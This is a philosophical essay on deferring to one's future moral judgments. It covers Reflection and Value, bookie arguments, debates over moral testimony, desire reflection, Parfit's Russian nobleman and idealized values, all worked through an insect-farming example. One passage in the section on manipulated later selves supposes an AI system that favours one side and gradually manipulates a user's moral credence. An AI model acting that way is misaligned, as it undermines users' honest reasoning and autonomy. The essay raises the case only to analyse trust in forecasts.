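Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent, and that both are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every reasonable measure.

Value generalises a result about evidence that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Someone who will look at free evidence before making a decision, and conditionalize on it, should expect to decide at least as well as she would without looking. Under Value, she likewise expects to decide at least as well if she waits for the expert's opinion as she would without it. If the expert is certain to know what her own opinions are, Value coincides with Reflection, as in Huttegger's result.

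Some modest judges fail this test. Hedden describes a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, adapted here to a burglary. A detective thinks Ann, Beth and Carl are equally likely to be guilty. If one of the women is guilty, he will learn only that the other is innocent. If Carl is guilty, he will learn that both women are innocent. His credence that a woman did it is now 2/3, but it is certain to fall, to 1/2 if a woman did it and to 0 if Carl did. He won't correct for this, because if he learns only that one woman is innocent, he won't realise that this is all he has learned.

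Suppose a man doesn't know who committed a crime, and someone offers him a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the culprit is a woman. He now thinks the ticket is worth about 67 cents, but his later self will refuse it whoever is guilty, so he would rather decide now. His later self's doubt about his own state of mind makes him a worse judge, so under Total Trust, the man should not defer to him.

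### Violating Reflection without a sure loss

Dorst and colleagues proved that a bookie who must fix her offers in advance can guarantee a profit exactly when the person's present credences violate Value. The man in Zollman and Dorst's coin example satisfies Value, so such a bookie cannot guarantee a profit from him.

The half of the proof that constructs the bets is simple. Suppose that Value fails because a person expects some option to be worth a dollar more than whatever her later self would choose. Today the bookie offers her a swap in which she receives whatever that option pays, gives up whatever her later self's choice would pay, and pays a 50-cent fee. She accepts because she expects to come out 50 cents ahead. Tomorrow the bookie offers to swap the first option's payoff for that of any other original option, and her later self takes the one she then prefers. The two swaps cancel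 out, so she has lost the 50-cent fee.

The woman whose later credence will be 0.9 or 0.2 violates Reflection, but if Value holds, no pair of fixed offers like this gives her even an expected loss.

Whether this vindicates her depends on what we allow the bookie to do. Nilanjan Das, extending a result of Williamson's, has shown that some people who satisfy Value still face a sure loss if they must pay whatever price their later credences make fair. Dorst and colleagues reply that a ticket costing 60 cents in one possibility and 70 in another is two different options. They doubt that losses from such tickets show irrationality, but say the matter needs more discussion. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether fixing the offers in advance restricts the bookie too much.

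Zollman and Dorst draw on cognitive science to explain how someone could remain ignorant of her own credences even after acting on them. They suggest that people consult their opinions by drawing samples from them. A man with credence 0.6 in a claim who draws ten samples would find a majority against it about one time in six. If he saw himself lean against the claim on one occasion, he couldn't be sure what his underlying credence was. Someone asked for her view of a difficult moral question may well be in this position.

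You can trust someone's judgment without adopting their estimates as your own, even if they know exactly what their estimates are, as long as the trust is limited to a single question. The post *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose announcement of a 75% chance of rain justifies an estimate of only 70%. If you have to choose before hearing her forecast, it can still be best to let her decide which bets on rain to accept. Suppose that she announces 95% just as often as 75%, and that it always rains when she announces 95%. A ticket that pays a dollar if it rains costs 72 cents, so she will buy it at either forecast. You expect to lose 2 cents when she announces 75% and gain 28 cents when she announces 95%, so you are better off letting her decide than refusing the ticket yourself.

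The woman in the insect-farming case can't excuse her mismatch in this way. The highest credence she expects to reach is 0.9, so no higher credence could compensate for overconfidence at 0.9. Supposing that she will be at least 0.9 confident that insect farming is wrong, even Dorst's weaker principle requires her to be at least 0.9 confident now, and she is at most about 0.55 confident.

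## Whether moral beliefs may rest on deference, even to oneself

Even if the woman in the insect-farming case is convinced that in a year she will know more and reason better, she might hesitate to raise her credence from 0.30 to 0.54, because it seems odd to think something wrong merely because she expects to think so later. Many philosophers find it similarly odd to take moral beliefs from other people, but they disagree about why it seems odd and whether that is a reason not to do it.

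### Google Maps and Google Morals

Someone who wants a tofu sandwich in New York can ask Google Maps for a restaurant's address and believe the answer. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a second app, Google Morals, which answers ethical questions. A user could ask whether the taste of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal, and believe the answer. This seems worse than believing Google Maps about an address, even if moral questions have objective answers and the app is reliable.

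Howell thinks the same contrast appears when people defer to themselves. If a man with amnesia discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion wrong, it seems problematic for him to adopt that view for that reason. It seems equally problematic for someone to judge abortion wrong now because he learns that he will one day judge it wrong. The expectation form of Reflection seems to require the woman to do much the same.

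Howell's complaint is modest. He accepts that children must defer and that sociopaths often should. He also allows that anyone who could learn a moral truth only by deferring or by making a substantial sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer. He claims only that it would have been better to reach the belief another way, and he attributes the shortcoming to the person rather than to her act of deferring.

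### Facts, applications and basic values

Howell also thinks that some kinds of moral deference are worse than others:

- **Empirical deference.** A man accepts that eating meat is wrong because his friend knows more than he does about which animals can suffer. This seems unproblematic, since he relies on his friend only for the facts.
- **Derivative deference.** A woman's parents ask her whether they were good parents. She thinks she should not lie and also thinks she should honour them, so she asks a priest who shares her values which consideration wins. This is somewhat troubling, and more so if she doesn't know which of her values he is applying.
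- **Foundational deference.** She adopts from the priest a value that she did not previously have and that does not follow from any she had. This is the most troubling kind.

A forecast of one's own judgment can involve all of these. The woman in the insect-farming case could reach 0.9 through new facts, an overlooked consequence of her principles, or a new basic principle. She usually can't say in advance which argument will move her, and much of her deference would therefore be derivative and partly blind. But her later self is more likely than a priest to be applying her own values.

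Suppose she refuses to defer about basic values, and so sets aside any chance of reaching 0.9 through a new basic principle, just as she set aside persuasion. By the same arithmetic as before, if new principles account for 0.10 of her 0.55 probability of ending at 0.9, her credence should still be 0.50. They would have to account for 0.40 to justify staying at 0.30. So even a completely successful objection to foundational deference leaves her with most of her reason to raise her credence, unless she expects her values to change a great deal.

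### Checking a moral adviser's record

Perhaps moral deference seems odd because reliable moral advisers are hard to identify. We can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but to check a moral adviser's record, we would need to know which of his past verdicts were right. If we can tell, we seem not to need him, and if we can't, we can't establish that he is reliable. Howell credits Sarah McGrath with developing this argument in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009).

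He gives several replies. A person who judges well about some values can test an adviser on those and then trust him about others. She can also take other people's word for his reliability, as most of us do with scientists. In the most advanced areas of science, only a few specialists can check one another's records, and nobody objects when outsiders defer to them. No one could check every source before trusting it, because each check would rely on another source.

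The first reply is of limited help with insect farming, since an adviser who is sensible about promises may have no special insight into creatures so unlike us. Controversy is a further problem. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) reports Paulina Sliwa's argument that trusting testimony about a disputed moral question is unreasonable because one can't expect to find a reliable source on any disputed question, moral or not. If people who have studied insect farming for years remain divided, the woman should treat her own arrival at 0.9 as weaker evidence than if they mostly agreed.

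An example from Enoch's *A defense of moral deference* (2014) seems to show that people can sometimes check someone's track record in moral judgment. *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, by Fritz, describes the example. Emotion easily sways Enoch's views about military action, while a colleague judges more carefully. The two have often disagreed at first, and over time Enoch has come to agree with the colleague. Fritz concludes that Enoch is surely justified in thinking his colleague more reliable than he is.

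But this is a record of agreement with Enoch's own later opinions, so it shows that the colleague is reliable only if those opinions were better than his earlier ones. Anyone who defers to their own later judgment has to establish that same kind of improvement. A colleague who was merely persuasive would build up the same record. Enoch's case is stronger because he also knows that emotion distorts his first reactions, a fault he can recognise without settling any question about war. The woman can look for similar signs by checking whether thinking hard about other moral questions left her with fewer factual errors and contradictions, or only with different opinions.

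*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation: people distrust moral deference because they distrust deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are. If so, the woman has less to worry about than most, provided that her year will leave her better placed.

Doubts about reliability count directly against having the foreseen credence. She should include them in her estimate of the expected distortion, D, and large enough doubts could justify her 0.30.

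### When someone else shapes the later self

Howell does not think that doubts about reliability explain the oddity, partly because they fit self-deference badly. He calls worries about self-manipulation "far fetched", and says that when one defers to oneself, any reason to suspect the person one defers to would be a reason to suspect one's own ability to find the truth. In a note he mentions an exception, the film *Memento*, in which a man who cannot form new memories deceives his later self. He also imagines using a brain scanner to find out what an adviser really thinks. The adviser could not lie, but adopting his belief would still seem problematic.

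The claim about one's own ability holds for lasting faults, such as a poor grasp of statistics, but fails when something will change the person in the meantime. A man who expects to take LSQ, a drug that will convince him he can fly, has good reason to distrust the judgments he will make this evening, but this gives him no reason to distrust his judgment now.

The scanner does not help here either. It would reveal whether an adviser was sincere, but not whether someone else had manipulated him into his belief. Suppose the AI system the woman consults favours one side, and a year of conversation with it brings her credence to 0.9. She will report that credence honestly, and a scanner would confirm that she is sincere. The AI system will have manipulated her without either her present self or her later self deceiving the other.

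Ordinary self-manipulation also becomes easier when people can choose their advisers. A man who wants to keep eating crickets could pick an adviser he knows will reassure him. He could then predict that he will end the year with a clear conscience and treat that prediction as evidence that he has nothing to feel guilty about, even though it would reflect little besides his present wish to keep eating them.

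The danger of manipulation therefore does matter to whether a forecast deserves trust. Howell can still set it aside for his own purpose, because he wants to explain why deferring seems wrong even to people who have no particular doubts about the source, and the danger of manipulation cannot explain that.

### Understanding why

A more popular explanation is that people who defer may know that something is wrong without understanding why. According to Hills, someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words and apply the reasoning to similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice and usually can't get them just from being told that an action is wrong. If the woman knows only that she will come to think insect farming wrong, she can't tell whether her reason will be the insects' pain or the number that die. So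 she won't know what to think about a silk farm, or about a small farm that kills its crickets painlessly.

Hills adds that an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If a shopkeeper gives the correct change only because someone told her it was right, her action is right but lacks full moral worth. Howell replies that a person who learns from a priest that lying is wrong may later tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. This is a better motive than obedience, though she still could not say what is wrong with lying.

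The objection so far is that deferring gives people less than they might have had. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) points out that this does not show they would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, makes a stronger objection. She argues that if a person can properly make up her own mind about a moral question, testimony without reasons is the wrong kind of reason for a moral judgment, however reliable the speaker. She distinguishes ordinary beliefs, which aim at knowledge and should respond to all the evidence, from "uliefs", which aim at understanding and should respond only to the reasons why a claim is true. The fact that the woman will later judge insect farming wrong is not a reason why it is wrong, so on this view it should not affect her ulief.

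If Hills is right, one part of a person's moral thinking is exempt from Reflection. But she allows that someone can have both a belief and a ulief about the same question, and that the two can conflict. She illustrates this with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which 65% of participants kept giving what they thought were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts. On one interpretation, they believed on the experimenter's authority that continuing was acceptable, while also judging for themselves, in response to the victim's screams, that it was wrong. The example shows the danger of trusting the wrong authority. It also shows that Reflection applies to ordinary beliefs, which include credences because a credence is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. The woman could have a credence of 0.54 that insect farming is wrong before reaching a judgment of her own.

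Fritz doubts that even people who seek understanding must ignore such evidence. He imagines two people, Ephraim and Wanda, who both form their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons. The only difference is that Wanda becomes slightly less confident when she learns that most people who have thought about a question for longer disagree with her. She keeps her belief and can still explain it and apply it to new cases, so she understands as much as Ephraim does.

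Fritz also distinguishes becoming less confident, suspending judgment, and switching to the opposite belief because someone else holds it. Only switching counts as deference, and he argues that the most plausible objections to moral deference do not apply to the other two responses. He does not discuss deference to oneself, but the distinction applies easily to the woman. When her credence that insect farming is wrong rises from 0.30 to 0.54, her credence that it is not wrong falls from 0.70 to 0.46, so she goes from leaning toward the view that it is not wrong to being undecided. The objections would matter more to someone whose forecast took her from 0.05 to 0.95, because she would then have a confident moral belief supported only by a prediction.

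Adopting a foreseen belief with that much confidence could also spoil the reflection. Hills suspects that it is hard to think a question through while already believing an answer, so a person usually has to suspend the belief first. A confidence of 0.54 leaves the question open for the woman, but if she became convinced today that insect farming is wrong, she might spend her year collecting support for that view. The forecast would then have partly caused her final verdict, making the verdict worse evidence than she had supposed.

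### Feelings and character

Howell thinks that a lack of understanding only partly explains what is wrong with moral deference. He describes Urkel, who has mastered the theory of ethics but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google Morals for his starting points. He can then explain and justify his conclusions as well as anyone, but he still seems to lack something. Ursula is bad at explaining her moral views, yet there is something admirable about her because she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it.

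On this account, Urkel lacks integration. A generous person believes she should give, wants to give, and feels good about it, and each of these supports the others. A belief she holds only on someone's word may lack such connections. Someone can accept that *Aida* is a great opera and be bored by it, or learn from an app that suffering is bad and not care about it. Subtle conflicts between an isolated belief and her other beliefs are also harder to notice.

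Howell applies this to self-deference. A belief may fit a person's character in the future but not now. In a year the woman might feel uneasy when she thinks about a cricket farm, but she can't acquire that feeling today by changing her credence.

Hills answers that trusting a reliable source could be the first step toward an integrated view, and that people's own intuitions can be isolated too. Someone might "just see" that stem cell research is all right without connecting this to anything else she thinks. Fritz adds that a person who only becomes less confident weakens a commitment she already had and takes on no new one that could be isolated. This is more likely to remove conflicts among her beliefs than to create them.

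Howell grants that moral beliefs formed by deference can meet the ordinary standards for knowledge. So his account shows that the woman would still have something to do after adopting her foreseen belief, but it cannot show that the belief is false or badly supported.

Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, argues that how people sustain their moral beliefs matters far more than how they first came by them. If a friend tells a man about arctic foxes in Kamchatka, he can go on believing her for twenty years on her word alone. But if she tells him that hunting the foxes to extinction would be wrong, it is disappointing if he still has no other reason for thinking so twenty years later. Knutzen thinks there is a presumption against moral deference, which other considerations can outweigh. He also thinks people should defer at the outset only when a matter is urgent, since otherwise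 they can suspend judgment and think.

By this standard, deferring to a later self is less worrying than deferring to an app, if the reflection will actually happen. At the end of her year, the woman will have her own reasons and can discard the forecast. The complaint applies fully to someone who keeps asking what she would conclude after long thought but never does the thinking. Knutzen makes an exception for people who will predictably deliberate worse later in life and may then have to rely on conclusions they reached earlier.

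### The risk of wronging others

Refusing to defer can also be a moral failing. In *Moral Deference*, Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. When following a moral expert would lower that risk, deferring is sometimes admirable and even required. Knutzen thinks Enoch goes too far in denying that anything counts against deference, but agrees that refusing to defer to someone better placed can be reckless.

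Suppose the woman runs a food bank and a company offers her a supply of cricket flour. Accepting would be wrong if insect farming is wrong, and refusing would be wrong if it is not, because families would go short for no good reason. Suppose also that the two wrongs are equally serious. At a credence of 0.30 that insect farming is wrong, accepting carries a 30% risk of acting wrongly and refusing a 70% risk. At her forecast of 0.54, the risks are 54% and 46%. If she has no reason to expect any distortion, 0.54 is her best estimate, and accepting the flour because she has not yet worked the matter out for herself would take a needless risk with the insects' welfare.

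The argument works only if the forecast is reliable. If persuasion explains so much of the forecast that her credence should still be 0.30, refusing the flour would be the riskier choice. So Enoch gives her a reason to act on a trustworthy forecast but no additional reason to think hers is trustworthy.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, explains why someone else's judgment is often safer than one's own. In one of her examples, a couple ask a friend whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more toward their wedding, because their own interests might bias them. In another, someone who can't always tell when an email is rude relies on a friend with a better ear, as an inexperienced doctor relies on a colleague to read an X-ray. Nobody finds these ordinary cases disturbing, though they all involve accepting another person's verdict. A later self can offer similar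 advantages. In ten years the couple will no longer have a bill to pay, so if they can predict what they will then think was fair, the prediction may be less biased than their present opinion.

Enoch still accepts that there is something fishy about moral deference. He relates this to the emotions that go with moral judgments, which are usually about the particular thing that is good or bad. A person who gives up crickets because she minds what happens to them differs from one who gives them up because she wants to avoid whatever is wrong. In *Moral Deference*, he also suggests that people are uneasy about any opaque moral evidence, meaning evidence that something is wrong but not why. A forecast of one's own verdict is opaque, which would explain why self-deference seems odd even if the forecast is informative.

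### What Reflection can still require

Suppose two moral advisers are each right nine times in ten, but only one explains his verdicts. A listener can learn more from the one who explains, but if she can't yet judge his explanations, she should give each adviser's verdict a credence of 0.9. A lack of understanding is a loss, but it does not make the verdict less likely to be true.

So the woman can't justify her 0.30 by saying that she does not yet see why insect farming would be wrong, because her present inability to explain the belief adds nothing to the expected distortion. If she expected to be unable to explain it even at the end of her year, that would suggest that persuasion rather than argument had brought her to 0.9, and she would have a reason to trust the forecast less.

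All of this assumes, as Howell does explicitly, that moral judgments can be true regardless of what the person making them thinks. Hills considers the view that moral truths depend on each individual's attitudes, and rejects it because it makes moral truth relative to each person. If that view were correct, the woman's later credence of 0.9 might be accurate about what is wrong by the attitudes she will have in a year, but she might learn very little from it about what is wrong by the attitudes she has now.

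## Telling a change of belief from a change of values

By the end of her year, the woman in the insect-farming case could reach a credence of 0.9 that insect farming is wrong either by learning something about crickets or simply by coming to care about them more. If she will reach it by learning that crickets feel pain, her later credence is evidence about crickets that she can use today. It is much less clear that she has evidence of anything if she will reach it by growing fond of them. Someone who expects to prefer oranges to bananas next year has no reason to conclude that oranges are better.

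Van Fraassen finds both a change of belief and a change of values in the story of Ulysses. Ulysses now values his safety above the Sirens' song, and he expects to reverse that ranking when he hears it. He also expects to believe, while he listens, that steering for the rocks will lead to peace and happiness. A shipwreck would prove that belief false, but it wouldn't show that a man who knew he would drown was wrong to think the song was worth it.

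### What Pierino's trades show

Pierino, the boy in van Fraassen's example, values a block at three marbles today and will value a marble at three blocks in a year, so he loses eight blocks through two trades that each seem fair to him at the time. According to van Fraassen, Pierino can't escape by foreseeing the loss and refusing the second trade, because he is sure that he will be indifferent to it. Van Fraassen concludes that anyone who wants to avoid such losses must satisfy a range principle for values, which says that their present exchange rate between two goods must lie within the range of rates they think they may later have. For example, if Pierino expected a block to be worth between four and six marbles next year, he could sell one today for three but would have to give at least four to buy it back.

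Losing the eight blocks leaves him worse off by both sets of values, since they are worth 24 marbles to him today and will be worth about 2.7 marbles to him in a year. So something is wrong with making both trades, but it doesn't follow that either exchange rate is wrong. When someone's credence in rain changes from 0.4 to 0.2, we can check the weather to see which figure was closer to the truth. The accuracy argument for Reflection depends on this, and there is no comparable way to find out whether blocks or marbles are the better toy.

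Pierino's mistake is more likely one of planning. If he keeps his three marbles, they will be worth nine blocks to him next year. A boy who took this into account would want far more than one block for them today. Since Pierino is content with one, he must be either ignoring his future tastes or siding against them. Ignoring them is imprudent in a child who only wants to enjoy his toys. Siding against them would make sense if he thought the change would be for the worse, which is a strange thing to think about marbles but not about political ideals.

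### A reflection principle for desires

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a counterpart of Reflection for desires. He takes his cue from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien": a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. His Desire Reflection principle is:

Des1(X) = E1(Des2(X))

Des1(X) and Des2(X) are how strongly she wants X, all things considered, now and at some later time, and E1 is her present expectation. Numbers for desires have no natural zero or unit, so it is doubtful that anyone can compare them across time. Arntzenius requires only that some permissible assignment of numbers make the two sides equal.

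The principle lets tastes change. In a note to *No Regrets*, Arntzenius allows a person to prefer the taste of bananas today while knowing that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she may not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for it. Pierino could comply by valuing next year's toys at next year's rate.

Someone who breaks the principle can lose money much as Pierino loses blocks. Suppose a man has a standing order for orange juice each morning. Today he would pay 10 cents to change the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but he knows that tomorrow he will pay 10 cents to change it back. If he makes both changes, he spends 20 cents and still gets juice. Arntzenius admits that the man could foresee this and keep his money, but still finds such a predictable switch deeply worrying.

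His own argument needs only a weaker principle, which forbids mismatches that come merely from conditionalizing on new evidence. To support it, he imagines a friend who starts with your credences and your utilities, so he values every outcome as you do. The friend then learns something he is not allowed to tell you, but he can advise you what to do. You should surely take his advice, and your better-informed later self is in the same position. The example is persuasive because the friend shares your utilities. If he wanted different things, his advice would depend on both what he had learned and what he wanted, and you could not tell which part to follow.

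A person who expects to regret a decision can't infer from this alone that her values will change, because on some theories of choice people can foresee regret even if their values stay fixed. Arntzenius imagines Mary, who may take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor expected her to take A alone, and nothing otherwise. She thinks the predictor is 90% reliable. Under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it, A alone is worth $9 and both boxes are worth $2. But Mary knows that once she sees what the boxes contain, taking both will look better by $1, whatever she sees. Arntzenius counts this against the theory, though a defender could count it against his principle against foreseeable regret instead.

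### The young Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman is the best-known objection to deferring to one's later values. The nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He has socialist ideals and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man she married as gone.

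Suppose giving the land away now has a desirability of 10 for him, and keeping it has a desirability of 0. He thinks there is a 60% chance that in middle age he will assign −10 to giving it away, and a 40% chance that he will still assign it 10. The expected desirability of giving it away is therefore −2, so Desire Reflection requires him to prefer keeping the land now. He would have to abandon his ideals today because he will probably abandon them later. That seems plainly wrong, since he regards the change he foresees as corruption. The money argument also has little force here. He might pay a lawyer to draw up the document and later be willing to pay another to undo it, but his wife's promise prevents the second payment.

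Van Fraassen's appeal to integrity implies that the nobleman should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons. But he may doubt that, once he owns the estate, he will be able to tell good reasons from reasons that merely suit him.

Even in this example, he may have reason to listen to his older self. By middle age he might have learned that peasants who receive land without tools or credit soon lose it to moneylenders. That information would serve his present ideals, but the document would prevent his older self from using it. He could improve the arrangement by letting his wife revoke the gift if he later gives her a reason he would accept today, such as news about moneylenders. She should refuse if his only reason is that he has come to see the value of an old family estate.

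A person can care about his future without adopting its opinions. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit 1984) describes a theory of self-interest on which people should give equal weight to all parts of their future, so nobody should postpone a pain if that would make it much worse. Parfit notes that most people accept this even if they reject the rest of the theory. The nobleman can accept it too, because a toothache at fifty will hurt as much as one today. But he isn't giving the land away for his own benefit, so looking after his older self doesn't commit him to sharing his older self's politics.

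It is harder to say what someone should do if he doesn't care about his future at all. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* discusses a person who takes physical risks because they make him feel free, and who says he couldn't care less about spending the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Philosophers dispute whether his future pain gives him a reason to be careful now. If it does, that is because the pain will happen to him, and he doesn't need to treat his later self as a better judge of anything.

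If the woman expects to be miserable as the part-owner of a cricket farm, she has a reason not to invest, even if insect farming is harmless. But her expected misery gives her no reason to raise her credence that insect farming is wrong.

### Being glad afterwards

People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines this inference, which is sometimes good and sometimes bad. A woman who dreads her morning swim may know from experience that she will be glad she went. She will be glad because swimming does her good, which it does even when she dreads it.

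Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl is deciding whether to have a baby. If she has one, she will love it and will be sincerely and reasonably glad that she had it. But if she waits ten years, she will love a different child just as much, and that child will probably have an easier start. Her gladness would come from her attachment to a particular child, which she does not have while she is still deciding, so her future gladness is a poor reason to have the baby now.

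In this case, each choice would lead her to endorse it. She would always prefer the life she was leading, so if her preference settled which of two lives was better for her, each would be better than the other. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist concludes that a person's preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for her. He thinks what counts is how she feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about it had she never led it.

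The same problem can affect moral forecasts. A man who buys a share in a cricket farm will probably become comfortable with killing crickets, because he will see it every day and earn his living from it. If he stays out of the business, he may well be glad that he had no part in the killing. His clear conscience as an owner would be no better evidence that killing crickets is acceptable than the clear conscience of the cricket eater who picks an adviser to reassure him.

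### What moral judgments are about

It is easy to tell beliefs from preferences when the subject is toys or fruit. Moral judgments seem to involve both, and how useful a forecast of them is depends partly on what those judgments are about.

If moral claims are objectively true or false, the woman's later judgment can be evidence about them, like a later judgment about the weather, and she can correct it for expected distortion in the same way. A change in what she cares about could also be evidence. People who care about a patient often notice signs of pain that others miss, and coming to care about crickets might help her see something true about how they should be treated. But the change is evidence that insect farming is harmful only if she would be less likely to undergo it if the farming were harmless.

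Others, called expressivists, hold that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts. On their view, someone who calls insect farming wrong is expressing disapproval of it. It is then unclear what a credence of 0.30 that insect farming is wrong could be. It can't just be weak disapproval, because she might be certain that insect farming is a minor wrong, or only half sure that it is a terrible one. Michael Smith raised a difficulty of this kind in 2002.

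Allan Gibbard's work suggests one answer. He represents a person's moral opinions by combinations of a way the world might be and a set of norms for judging it. The woman can divide her confidence among these combinations:

| | Insect pain would outweigh the benefits of farming | Insect pain would not outweigh them |
|---|---|---|
| Crickets feel pain | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Crickets do not feel pain | 0.30 | 0.20 |

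If pain is the only thing at issue, insect farming is wrong only in the top left cell, so her credence that it is wrong is 0.30. If she learns that crickets feel pain, conditionalization raises this to 0.60. No discovery about whether crickets feel pain can raise it above 0.60 while her norms stay the same. So if she foresees a credence of 0.9, she must expect to change her mind about how much insect pain matters.

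The table lets an expressivist have a moral credence, but it doesn't support Reflection equally for its rows and its columns. Her confidence in the top row can be closer to or further from the truth about crickets. Expressivism holds that there is no such independent truth about the left column, so the accuracy argument doesn't apply to it. She can still approve of some ways of changing her attitudes and disapprove of others. She might welcome becoming less squeamish and dread becoming callous. If she defers to a later attitude, it is because she already approves of how she will come to hold it.

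### Idealized values

The remaining view is that a person's moral judgments are about her idealized values, the ones she would hold after reflecting under specified good conditions. Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, thinks objective moral truth is unlikely, but he says people can still be mistaken about morality because they can be wrong about what they would value if they were "perfectly wise and informed".

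On this view, the outcome of ideal reflection would make the answer right, rather than just being evidence for it. The woman's year with an AI system will fall well short of ideal, so its outcome is only evidence of where better reflection would lead her. She can still estimate an expected distortion, but she has to measure it from her idealized values, so she first needs to know what counts as ideal reflection.

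Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which determines what a person can do, and a strategy, which is how she uses that environment. In his favourite environment, she lives somewhere comfortable with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries to be neutral about values. She can also run experiments in virtual reality, for example to find out what she would value if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. With a conservative strategy she protects the convictions she already has, while with an open-minded one she learns as much as she can before forming any. The more open-minded her strategy, the more she defers to moral reflection.

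Deferring makes most sense if a person's idealized values are, in Gloor's words, "here for us to discover", meaning that open-minded reflection would lead her to one answer. Gloor calls her values under-defined if she would reach very different answers on different occasions or remain undecided. In that case, the 0.54 that the woman gets by averaging two possible verdicts may not be an estimate of any single answer.

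Gloor thinks the truth is somewhere in between, because people have to make judgment calls about how to reflect. Someone who reflects alone may grow lonely and bored, while someone who brings friends may start to seek their approval. In his favourite environment for reflection, the rest of the world is paused, so a person who would have devoted her life to ending poverty may never feel the urgency that would have moved her to do it. Gloor asks why someone qualified to decide how to reflect at the outset can't form some moral convictions just as early, since she has probably had more practice with ordinary moral questions than with designing experiments on copies of herself.

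This argument is stronger for Gloor's imagined retreat than for a year of reading and discussion, which most people know how to organise. He also accepts that open-minded reflection is clearly right for people who don't yet know what the main moral options are. Further reflection is riskier for someone with a settled conviction, because she could lose something she cares about. He compares her to an athlete who trains for marathons because that is what fitness means to her. Learning that a sprinter's idea of fitness is equally defensible gives the athlete no reason to stop running long distances.

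### Who chooses the procedure

Gloor draws on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who doubts that idealized values can settle what a person should value. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. After reading it, he would think it had opened his eyes, but now he is inclined to call it brainwashing. Knowing what the book would do to him doesn't tell him whether ideal reflection would include reading it.

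Requiring full information is one way to try to define ideal reflection without consulting anyone's attitudes, but it faces two problems. Carlsmith points out that only a mind vastly larger than a human one could hold so much information, and its values might be unrecognisable. That mind would still have to decide between conflicting desires, and facts alone cannot settle that choice.

The procedure the person favours now is not a reliable alternative, because people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as about what to value, and they can also be mistaken about it. The altruist might favour reading every book he can find without realising where this would lead. Telling him to use the procedure he would favour after ideal reflection is circular, like a group choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. His approval of the procedure afterwards isn't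 enough either, because someone who had been successfully brainwashed would also approve of the procedure that changed him.

Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can't make all of a person's choices for him. In the passage Gloor quotes, Carlsmith writes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now". He still thinks people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers and trust some more than others. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend would be free to reject that self, even if every good procedure led to it.

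Deferring to reflection is also a choice. Gloor observes that a person can postpone forming convictions until her reflection is under way, but that doing so makes her someone who trusts the procedure more than her present moral intuitions. He thinks this suits only some people, and that the same person may reasonably defer on some questions and not others.

This reply seems right, so Carlsmith's argument is no objection to deferring as such. But before her year begins, the woman does need to be able to give a reason to trust it. She may think, without any theory of ideal reflection, that anyone should check the facts and hear the best arguments on both sides before condemning an industry. This reason would justify trusting what she learns from the studies and arguments, but not every change that the year might make to her.

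### A case that mixes the two

Suppose she can foresee roughly how she would reach 0.9. She will read studies of how crickets respond to injury, and these will raise her credence that crickets feel pain from 0.5 to 0.95. She will also keep a tank of crickets in her kitchen and become fond of them, which will raise her credence that insect pain would outweigh the benefits of farming from 0.6 to 0.95. If she treats the two questions as independent, as in the table, her credence that insect farming is wrong will be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

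She can separate the two changes by imagining that her future self writes a letter to her present self. If she described the studies, her present self would have good reason to think it more likely that crickets feel pain. If she wrote only that she had grown fond of her crickets, her present self would learn little about how much their pain matters. Her fondness might have led her to notice something, perhaps that an injured cricket stops eating, but she could put that in the letter too.

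She can also ask whether other people would change in the same way. A cricket farmer who read the same studies should become more confident that crickets feel pain, whatever he thought of his business, but he need not come to care about their pain any more than he does now. She can also ask how she would have changed if she had spent the year working on a cricket farm. The studies would have reported the same results, but she would probably have got used to killing crickets instead of becoming fond of them.

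How the change will feel is a less reliable sign, because she may well experience both parts as discoveries. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that people would give up all their other values to keep eating it. He suggests that this might feel to them like becoming convinced of a morality centred on candy.

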